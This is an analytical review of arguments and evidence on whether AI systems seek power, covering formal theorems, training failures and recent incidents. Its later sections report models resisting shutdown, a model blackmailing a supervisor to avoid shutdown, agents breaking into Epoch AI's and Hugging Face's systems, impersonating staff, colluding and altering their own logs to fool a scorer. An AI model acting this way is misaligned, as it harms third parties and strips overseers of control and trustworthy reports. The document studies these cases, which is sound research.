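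The same reasoning makes Dreamland less convincing as a remedy. An agent with a goal in the outside world, such as building a bridge, would value the states in Dreamland about equally but the states outside very differently. It would probably avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. This is a reasonable case for the original conclusion, but it assumes that the agent's goal concerns the outside world, an assumption the theorem was not supposed to need.

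Thorstad also objects that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe depends on agents that would disempower humanity. He thinks the theorem fits better at a later step in the argument, where it would help explain why people could not simply switch off an AI that was already trying to take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

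Power in the theorem's sense can be harmless. An agent has more of it when it is better placed to achieve whatever it wants, which could be something good, such as saving the whales. Wanting to avoid shutdown can still give an agent a reason to take power from people, because it may benefit from weakening the control of anyone who can switch it off. But it could also make itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off, just as an employee who fears dismissal might do better work rather than sabotage the boss. The theorem does not show which of these an agent would choose.

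His remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but this does not show that he could easily have become one, because he acquired his values through his upbringing and his ability to learn from it, not at random. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more shuffles in which he prefers crime, without making him any more dangerous.

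This seems correct, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They note that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, though this may be hard. Counting arrangements is a sensible way to guess when nothing is known about an agent's goals, but people do know something about how they train AI systems. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of how one family of language models changes during training, fairly concludes from this kind of criticism that convergence holds under certain conditions, and that the critics have changed what the evidence has to show without removing the concern.

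### Does training change the count?

An extension of the theorem partly answers the objection about shuffled values. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramar of the AI company DeepMind, counts only goals that fit an agent's training. A goal fits if the agent's behaviour in every situation it met during training would have been the best way to pursue that goal.

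More than one goal usually fits an AI's training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit its training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider the trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or continue. For any goal that fits the training and makes the agent choose shutdown, they construct another goal by swapping the value of shutdown with the value of another unfamiliar state that the agent could keep returning to. The new goal still fits the training, because neither state came up there. But it makes a patient agent continue, since the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly, whereas shutdown gives its reward only once in this model.

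If there are n states like this, there are n different swaps, so for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour continuing. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is 3/4 with three such states, as in the small case, and 99% with 99.

The proof depends on several assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and must be equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit its training. It must give heavy weight to future rewards, and its rewards must never be negative. If they could be, running for longer might lower its total reward, and shutting down might be the better option. The agent must also be unable to get from the new situation back to any state it met in training.

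The assumption of equal likelihood is the weakest, because it treats the value of an unfamiliar state as if training had no bearing on it. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds would still stop at red lights in Lisbon. Even the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal, carried over a simple pattern from training, which was to run to the end of the level. Training can leave an agent with a bad goal, but it does not seem to leave the agent valuing unfamiliar states at random. Krakovna and Kramar therefore show that good behaviour in training does not rule out avoiding shutdown later, but they give much less reason to believe the exact proportion.

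### What follows if the goals really are random?

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and still finds only limited support for Bostrom's view. He imagines an ideally rational agent called Sia and looks for kinds of choice that she is more likely to make than she would by chance. Whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. Sia therefore tends towards one action only if the desires favouring it are more probable overall than those favouring the other.

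Gallow finds three tendencies. The first is to leave less to chance. If Sia can have A, have B or toss a coin between them, the coin is never her only best choice, because its expected value is the average of the two and can't be higher than both. The second is to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected, and the third is to choose actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources.

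An agent can tend to keep its options open without tending to seek power. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that random desires give at best weak support to the idea that building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The paper is partly a reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's objections in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of Thorstad's 2026 paper. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems depend on narrow assumptions about rewards and environments. He replaces Markov decision processes with decision trees, which branch at each choice and each chance event. The agent has preferences over final outcomes and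 picks the branch with the best expected result.

For Tarsney, a position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities of outcomes. In the simplest version, the more powerful position offers everything another position offers and something more, and an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose it. In a stronger version, the extra power helps whatever outcome the agent prefers, as additional money or computing resources might, and any agent that cares at all about how things turn out will choose the more powerful position.

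These results largely avoid Thorstad's objection about shuffled values because they don't depend on how an agent came by its goals or on counting states. Whatever an agent wants, having more options can't leave it worse off, as long as it keeps the options it had and gives up nothing to get the new ones. Gallow says that a claim like this is easy to establish because it is nearly true by definition. Tarsney replies that it still has consequences for behaviour, because an agent that would gain from a stronger position will accept some risk to reach it.

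The conclusion about survival is less secure. A dead agent has no options left, and Tarsney suggests that a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, so it has at least as much power. He admits that this is somewhat idealised. For example, doing nothing will not satisfy an agent whose goal is its own destruction.

Free options are also rare, because most choices add some options and remove others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose three candidates are standing in an election. In one position, an agent can veto a candidate, which leaves the other two with equal chances. In another, it can campaign for a candidate, which gives that candidate a 60% chance of winning and the others 20% each.

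An agent that likes two of the candidates and dislikes the third should prefer the veto, because the veto guarantees a winner it likes, while campaigning gives it an 80% chance of one. An agent that likes only one candidate should prefer to campaign, because that raises its chance of a winner it likes from 50% to 60%. The more attractive position depends on how easily the agent is satisfied, so someone who knows nothing about its goals can't tell which it is.

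Tarsney's result is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for achieving a goal. When many agents compete and none has a good chance of gaining that much power, he thinks instrumental convergence may not help much in predicting what they will do.

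Even an agent that could gain near-absolute power has to weigh that against what it would lose by failing. Suppose a successful attempt to take power is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the agent can expect 0.9 without trying, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it can expect only 0.001, a 0.2% chance is enough. An AI that wants to run a good conference is probably in the first situation, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values the trillionth as much as the first, is much closer to the second.

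Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that aligning them will be hard. He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone's suggestion, all of them have absolute power over the toppings at once. They cannot all have this power if they want different things and refuse to give way. An AI with great power could likewise leave people with plenty of power too, provided its goals gave it a reason to defer to them.

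## Would training produce an AI that pursues power to a catastrophic degree?

An agent with a reason to seek power may still hold back because of its other values. Whether an AI has such values depends largely on its training.

### How training can instil the wrong goal

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals indirectly. They score its behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The system can end up with a bad goal because the scoring rewards the wrong behaviour, or because the system learns an unintended goal even when the scoring is correct.

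Reward misspecification occurs when the score measures something other than what the developers want. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Rewarding only wins would have taught the agent very little at first, because it could not have told which of its many moves had helped. The agent therefore earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. If the full course had 20 targets worth one point each, and the lagoon had three that kept coming back, seven circles would earn the agent 21 points, more than it could get by finishing the course.

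The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the score is right but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers also trained an agent to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys, where picking up every key was useful. When they moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

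Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a reward for reaching a goal also rewards any reliable means of reaching it. An agent may therefore come to want the means for its own sake, as this agent seemed to want keys. Power is a reliable means to many goals. If extra computing time or wider access helped an AI with thousands of training tasks, it might keep seeking them when no task required them. It would then be seeking power as a final goal, without having to work out that power was useful.

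More varied training does not always prevent this. In another experiment, an agent trained to find cheese in a maze learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese usually was. The problem persisted even when the researchers put the cheese elsewhere in some of the training mazes.

### Why a wrong goal may be hard to detect

Developers could correct a bad goal if they noticed it in time, but a system's behaviour may not reveal it. The key collector seemed to behave sensibly until the researchers changed its surroundings. Inspecting a system's internal workings is also difficult, because a single artificial neuron can store information about unrelated things, such as dogs and cars. Thorstad, though sceptical of the argument for catastrophe, accepts that current systems are hard to interpret and that a system aiming to disempower people would have a reason to hide that aim.

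Training can also reward deception by accident. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball while human assessors watched through a camera. It learned to hover its arm between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The agent did not need any concept of lying to learn this, because its reward was the assessors' approval. Testing a finished system has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well in a test and differently afterwards.

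### How bad would the goal have to be?

Thorstad expects some bad goals of both kinds to escape detection. He argues that this doesn't prove much, because the argument for catastrophe requires systems that would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in exchange for something else they want. He describes two ways a system could be that badly misaligned.

One possible failure is "catastrophic underweighting", in which the system gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. Suppose a well-designed AI would count disempowerment as a loss of a billion points. An AI that counted it as a loss of only ten would accept it for a gain of eleven.

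The other is "rapid swamping", in which the system wants something else so much that a feasible amount of it outweighs even a proper concern for people. An AI might count disempowerment as a loss of the full billion points but gain a point for every paperclip, with no limit. It would then favour a takeover that let it make more than a billion extra paperclips. If paperclips could earn it at most a thousand points, it would still be misaligned, but no quantity of them would be worth a takeover.

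A well-known story from Stuart Russell illustrates a catastrophic failure. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments. Thorstad finds this plausible for a system that knows only a simple formula, but not for one that understands what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he suggested giving people tumours, it refused because the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

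He makes a similar point about misgeneralisation. Many of the standard examples involve very simple systems, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer and narrower as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He argues that none of the known examples comes close to the degree of misalignment that the argument requires.

Thorstad is right that a small flaw is not proof of a catastrophic one. His conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because he described an atrocity and asked the model whether it would commit it, and that question is easy to answer well. The model also had no task to complete and nothing to gain from the wrong answer. A good answer may not predict how a model will act during a task, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face could probably have explained why people should not break into other people's computers.

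### Do language models understand too much to fail this way?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a fuller case that language models avoid the classic failures. They focus on language agents, programs that call on a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, for example, an agent named Sam Moore started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking other residents for their votes. The program kept a written record of what he observed, and the language model used the important parts to plan his next day.

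A developer can tell such an agent to try to win the boat race, and it will have no reason to circle in a lagoon instead. If it knows that keys are only for opening chests, it will stop collecting them when it has enough. People can also read its plans, or have a weaker AI check them, and disable an agent that is planning to gain power.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this reasoning to Carlsmith's estimates, which give roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe if sufficiently capable AI is built. In their more cautious illustration, they assume language agents halve two of the probabilities (that alignment is much harder and that power-seeking grows to full disempowerment) and reduce the probability of power-seeking itself by a quarter, which lowers the risk to about 1.9%. In their bolder illustration, they divide the first two by ten and halve the third, which lowers the risk to 0.05%.

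The usual answer is that a model could understand a value without being motivated by it, just as a skilled fraudster knows what an honest person would say. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts this, but notes that language models have to learn concepts like honesty very early, from a vast amount of human writing. This could help, for example, when developers later reward honest answers, because the model already has a concept of honesty for the reward to strengthen, whereas the key collector had no concept of what keys were for.

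Language models can still misgeneralise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that had learned to give helpful answers to harmless questions. When someone asked it how to steal without getting caught, it explained how. It understood the question, but it seemed to have learned to be helpful even when the answer was harmful.

Their argument also contrasts language agents with agents that learn by reinforcement, but this contrast largely no longer holds. They expected language agents to struggle with tasks that require practical know-how or experiment, and warned that this would encourage developers to invest in reinforcement learning. Developers now widely use reinforcement learning on language models themselves, for example by giving them maths and coding problems that a program can mark. The instructions are in plain English, but the marks used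 to train the model again come from a formula, which can measure the wrong thing.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered whether the underlying language model might secretly pursue its own goals. They replied that nobody tells the model its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to manipulate those answers. That argument is hard to maintain when developers train models specifically to work as agents. Being able to read an agent's plans is still an advantage, provided the agent follows the plan it writes.

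### When would seeking power be worth it to the AI?

In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. He sets out what else has to be true before an AI with some reason to seek power would try to gain it.

The AI must be a planning agent, as in his 2021 report, and its plans must determine what it does. It must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and it must consider seeking power. This condition would fail if the AI kept getting distracted, or if it never thought of taking over more computers while looking for a way to finish its work.

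It must also care, at least a little, about how its actions affect the world, and over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI that cared only about following certain rules would not meet this condition. Neither would one that had ten minutes to finish a piece of code and did not care what happened afterwards, because it would have no time to break into other computers and use them.

Carlsmith still expects the demand for useful AI to produce systems that meet most of these requirements. He is less sure about long-term aims, since many commercial tasks are short. But an AI could acquire long-term aims by accident, for example if it learns to avoid harm and counts harm in the distant future.

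Finally, seeking power must look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad failure would be, and how happy she is in her job.

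Carlsmith does not give a formula, but a simple one captures most of this. If p is her chance of success, A is the value of the money to her, I is her dislike of what she would have to do to get it, and F is the cost of failing, then the expected value of the theft is

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F

Suppose an employee is deciding whether to steal some money. Succeeding would be worth 100 to her, failing would be worth -80, and her job is worth 20. She should steal only if the expected value of trying is greater than the value of keeping her job.

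| Chance of success | Dislike of lying and stealing | Expected value of the theft | Value of her job | Is stealing the better option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | −5 | 20 | No |
| 95% | 30 | 62.5 | 20 | Yes |
| 95% | 90 | 5.5 | 20 | No |

With a dislike of 30, she should steal only if her chance of success is above two in three. With a dislike of 90, she should not steal even if success is certain. This condition could therefore fail for an AI whose values are far from perfect if it expects to be caught, has strong scruples about the methods, or is satisfied with its ordinary work. Societies similarly discourage theft both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

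Carlsmith finds it much less clear that this last condition will hold by default. He thinks the classic argument seemed simpler because it imagined a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI would hardly need to worry about failing. It could also choose a method that avoided conflict with most of its scruples, such as one that involved no lying if it disliked lying. It would then take over if it saw even a small advantage in the result.

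However, a strong enough objection to disempowering humanity would still protect people. An AI can avoid lying by choosing a different method, but every method of taking over involves disempowering humanity. If the AI objects strongly enough to that outcome in itself, it will find even an easy takeover unattractive. Thorstad's question about the degree of misalignment therefore matters most when the AI is most powerful, because by then fear of failure and dislike of particular methods offer little protection.

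### Do models become more goal-directed or more erratic?

Carlsmith's condition that an AI must stick to its plans is one that researchers can partly test. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

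error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results are scattered around their average. Suppose one bathroom scale reads 3 kilograms too high on average, with a variance of 1. Its error, bias squared plus variance, is 9 + 1 = 10, and variance makes up 10% of it. Another scale reads 1 kilogram too high on average, with a variance of 3. Its error is 1 + 3 = 4, but variance makes up 75% of it. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". A system can therefore become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more erratic.

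The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors were. Harder questions explain only part of this, because even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were more erratic, though about as accurate on average.

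Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, and they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

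Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, Carlsmith's original fourth and fifth premises become less likely, because an AI that keeps abandoning its plans would find it hard to take over the world.

Their measure does not rule out dangerous plans, however, because it compares separate attempts at a task. Suppose an agent makes and carries out a careful plan to seize other people's computers in one attempt out of a hundred. If a seizure counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the average is 0.01, which gives a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0099. The measure would treat 99% of the error as erratic, even though the agent seized the computers deliberately.

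Hägele and colleagues also believe the goals in their tasks were well specified. If developers reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to make up most of the error as models become more capable, because a capable model will be very good at pursuing whatever earned the reward. Their findings are therefore more reassuring about accidental goals than about reward misspecification.

Models can also complete longer tasks than they used to, which requires some persistence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, cautions that this trend compares successive generations of models and does not show that any particular model becomes more reliable. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the software around them, which can break a task into parts and keep notes. This distinction may not matter much for the argument about power-seeking,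 because a model that loses track of a plan by itself could still carry it out with such software.

### Does training on tasks encourage power-seeking?

If power helps with nearly any goal, rewarding a model for completing tasks might make it more inclined to seek power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tested this on a small language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. At each point, the model responded to the same 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each response contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

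| Stage of training | Share of responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning to imitate example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps | 22.4% |
| At the end | 11.8% |

Between the first stage and the end of training, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and three started. A larger model in the same family also finished lower than it began, at 22.4% compared with 35.5%. The early rise is less certain than the later fall, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak but on 88% at the end. The study also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, which could have cut off a model before it reached its answer if it had learned to reason at length.

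These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes a model more power-seeking. But the training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, and extra money or computers are little help with those. Training an AI to run a business for a year would be a much better test, because power would help with that. The study also measured only what the model wrote, so it cannot show what the model would do if it had the opportunity.

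Earlier research had found that teaching a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested whether learning to cheat on programming tasks would have the same effect. The researchers trained two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family on such tasks, and one learned to exploit flaws in the reward. As training went on, that copy became more likely to be deceptive about its use of tools and to sabotage oversight, while the other became less likely to do either.

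This weakens Thorstad's case in one respect, because a small error in a reward can evidently cause a wider range of bad behaviour than the error would suggest. Sabotaging oversight is especially worrying, since it could prevent people from noticing the problem. But although the study shows how far misbehaviour can spread from one kind of task to another, it doesn't show how much harm a model would accept to gain power. A model that lies about its tools could still weigh the harm of disempowering humans heavily enough never to pursue it.

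The copy that did not learn to cheat also gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that careful rewards can make a model more honest as well as more capable. Such rewards are easiest to design when a program can check the work. They will be much harder to design for an AI that manages a company for five years, because the people judging its results may see only what it chooses to report.

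## Do today's AI systems seek power?

Arguments about training can only suggest what AI systems might come to want. By late 2026, there was also a growing record of what they do when they have a chance to gain or keep power. People mostly agree on what the systems did but disagree about why.

### What would count as evidence?

A man still in a museum an hour after closing might be waiting to steal a painting. He might also have missed the closing announcement, or be an actor in a film that the museum has agreed to host. The case against him would be much stronger if he had a painting under his coat, hid from the guard who told him to leave, and was not in a film.

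In a strong case of power-seeking, an AI system would, without permission, gain or protect something that gives it power, such as access to computers. It would continue after someone told it to stop or blocked its way. It would also be acting for reasons of its own, rather than because of an instruction, a role it was playing, or a test it could not pass honestly.

The reasons for a model's behaviour are the hardest part to establish. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This often explains a decision in plain English, but it may leave out things that influenced the model. A good experiment therefore also changes one part of the situation to see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a model that resists shutdown to preserve itself should resist harder when told that the shutdown will be permanent, while one that resists only to finish its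 task should stop when told that shutting down matters more.

Real incidents don't allow such neat comparisons, but they show what a system did outside a made-up scenario. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to find out whether the agent deceived people, whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour.

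### Do models let people switch them off?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive existing test of shutdown resistance. The researchers gave 13 leading models maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a program that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

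The simplest innocent explanation is that the models were following their instructions to solve the problems and had no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt that work. Schlatter and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to allow shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that the instruction took priority over every other instruction.

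An interpretability team at Google DeepMind then made the request even clearer. When the team explained to three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to ask for the next problem, all resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down so developers could wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

That result is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive, because a model that wanted to survive should have resisted more when told it would be permanently replaced. The result fits much better with a model that is trying to work out which of two instructions its users care about. Some doubt remains, because a model might also recognise a test of self-preservation and give the answer its testers hope for.

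Grok 4 is a more worrying case because it was told to allow shutdown even if the problems were unfinished, and it ignored that instruction two-thirds of the time. This shows that an AI can resist shutdown without valuing its own survival, though we can't conclude from it that Grok 4 did value its survival.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose an agent will solve ten more problems if it keeps running and none if it shuts down. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button unless the agent interferes, which reduces the chance to 10%. The agent solves nine problems on average if it interferes and five if it doesn't. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects from running will try to keep the button from being pressed, and one that prefers what it expects from shutting down will try to press it.

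One of those assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad discusses ways around the theorem. His first example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks. A model could likewise prefer to finish its problems but prefer to stop if someone asks it to. GPT-5 and o3 behaved roughly this way once they had a clear request.

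Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers act to prevent it. He denies that we can learn much from the experiment about systems whose actions would lead to a catastrophe. It was a single study of a single task, working through maths problems, nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, and one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the experiment. But the last reason applies mainly to the runs in which models were told to allow shutdown, because three models resisted when they were not told to. In ordinary use, people will not always know in advance that they need to give that instruction, or how forcefully to word it.

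### Blackmail and impossible tasks

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published another test. Researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This looks like an attempt to protect the model's continued operation, and it is hard to explain as obedience to instructions.

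The best innocent explanation for the blackmail is that the model was playing a role. The scenario combined a deadline, a secret and a person whom the secret could ruin, which is rare in real inboxes but common in thrillers. A model that has learned from fiction might resort to blackmail because that is how such stories usually continue. This is only partly reassuring, since an AI that acts out a thriller while connected to a real email account could still ruin somebody. Researchers can test the role-playing explanation by varying the scenario, for example by keeping the affair but removing the threat of shutdown. If the blackmail continued, self-protection would be a poor explanation. Thorstad notes that both sides accept that this sort of evidence is still limited.

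In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs tested agents on a task with no solution. It asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics test belonging to the research organisation Epoch AI. It also repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up.

About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. They looked for administrators' login details and tried more than 200 times to reach records of past tests. Some posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and got back to the real one. Epoch AI also set up a hotline for agents to write to its employees, and received 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini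 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.

These agents sought access without permission and kept going when people blocked them, so the case has two of the three features. The evidence about motive is much weaker. Nobody told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but they were ordered never to give up on an impossible task, which leaves an obedient agent with few honest options. Researchers could test how much the order contributed by giving the same task to agents that are free to report failure.

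The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found unauthorised behaviour in tests of agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. The Hindustan Times reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals alone don't show that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour, because they also depend on how often each model ran and on which tasks. Deceiving people is also a standard hacking technique, so a model may use it as a tool without wanting influence over anyone.

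Clear examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals are harder to find than headlines suggest. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered the public a bounty for clear and reproducible cases of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 submissions in five weeks and gave awards to nine. Some of the others may have been real, since a true case can be difficult to reproduce or explain. But the small number of awards suggests that anecdotes about misbehaving agents often turn out to be unfounded, or at least much less convincing, when somebody checks them.

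### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

The best evidence about motive comes from the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

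The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must use one particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag, as proof. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the program cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in the attack.

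Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these and received full marks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained in the approved way. They therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's systems.

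METR had AI models read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and list every reason the agents gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
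| To explore whatever opportunities turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of the 100 was to understand or reach the scorer. For roughly 30 others, it was to find solutions or other agents' records, and the listed reasons do not include seeking power for its own sake.

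Two thirds of the agents did, however, show an interest in gaining more access to infrastructure. This comes close to what instrumental convergence predicts, because a login is useful for many purposes. Many agents could not explain how the attack would help with their own task, but hoped it would turn up something useful. One reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that general capabilities could be useful to its community of peers. A broad search need not mean a general appetite for power, since an agent may be looking for something specific without knowing where to find it, but in this case the agents were searching another company's systems.

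The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but not why so many were willing to break into another company. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

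Some agents held back. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another stayed in the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did overall. Only three to six agents appear to have considered alerting a human, and none did.

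### Did the agents try to protect themselves?

Some of the group's agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own programs or ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. An agent that wanted above all to keep running would have been unlikely to volunteer. One coordinator approved an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". Another agent was reluctant to give up the rest of its run, but appears to have gone ahead after a second agent pressed it to keep its promise.

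This is weak evidence against self-preservation as a goal in its own right, because many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose. It also doesn't rule out agents protecting a group even when doing so harms them. A group of AI systems that helps its members gain access could be dangerous even if none of them tries to preserve itself.

The agents also worked hard to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained successful alterations, though all the ones it found were small tests. In the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but hardly ever about hiding from people. An agent planning to take power from people would have had more reason to hide from them.

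There is little evidence about whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop. Most of the important ones ended abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Some of the remaining agents waited or reported that the route no longer worked, but others went back to attacking an internal OpenAI system and gained administrator access to it. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and by 8 July a new batch of agents had started two more. This looks like a habit the models bring to each new task rather than a single plan that survived from one batch to the next.

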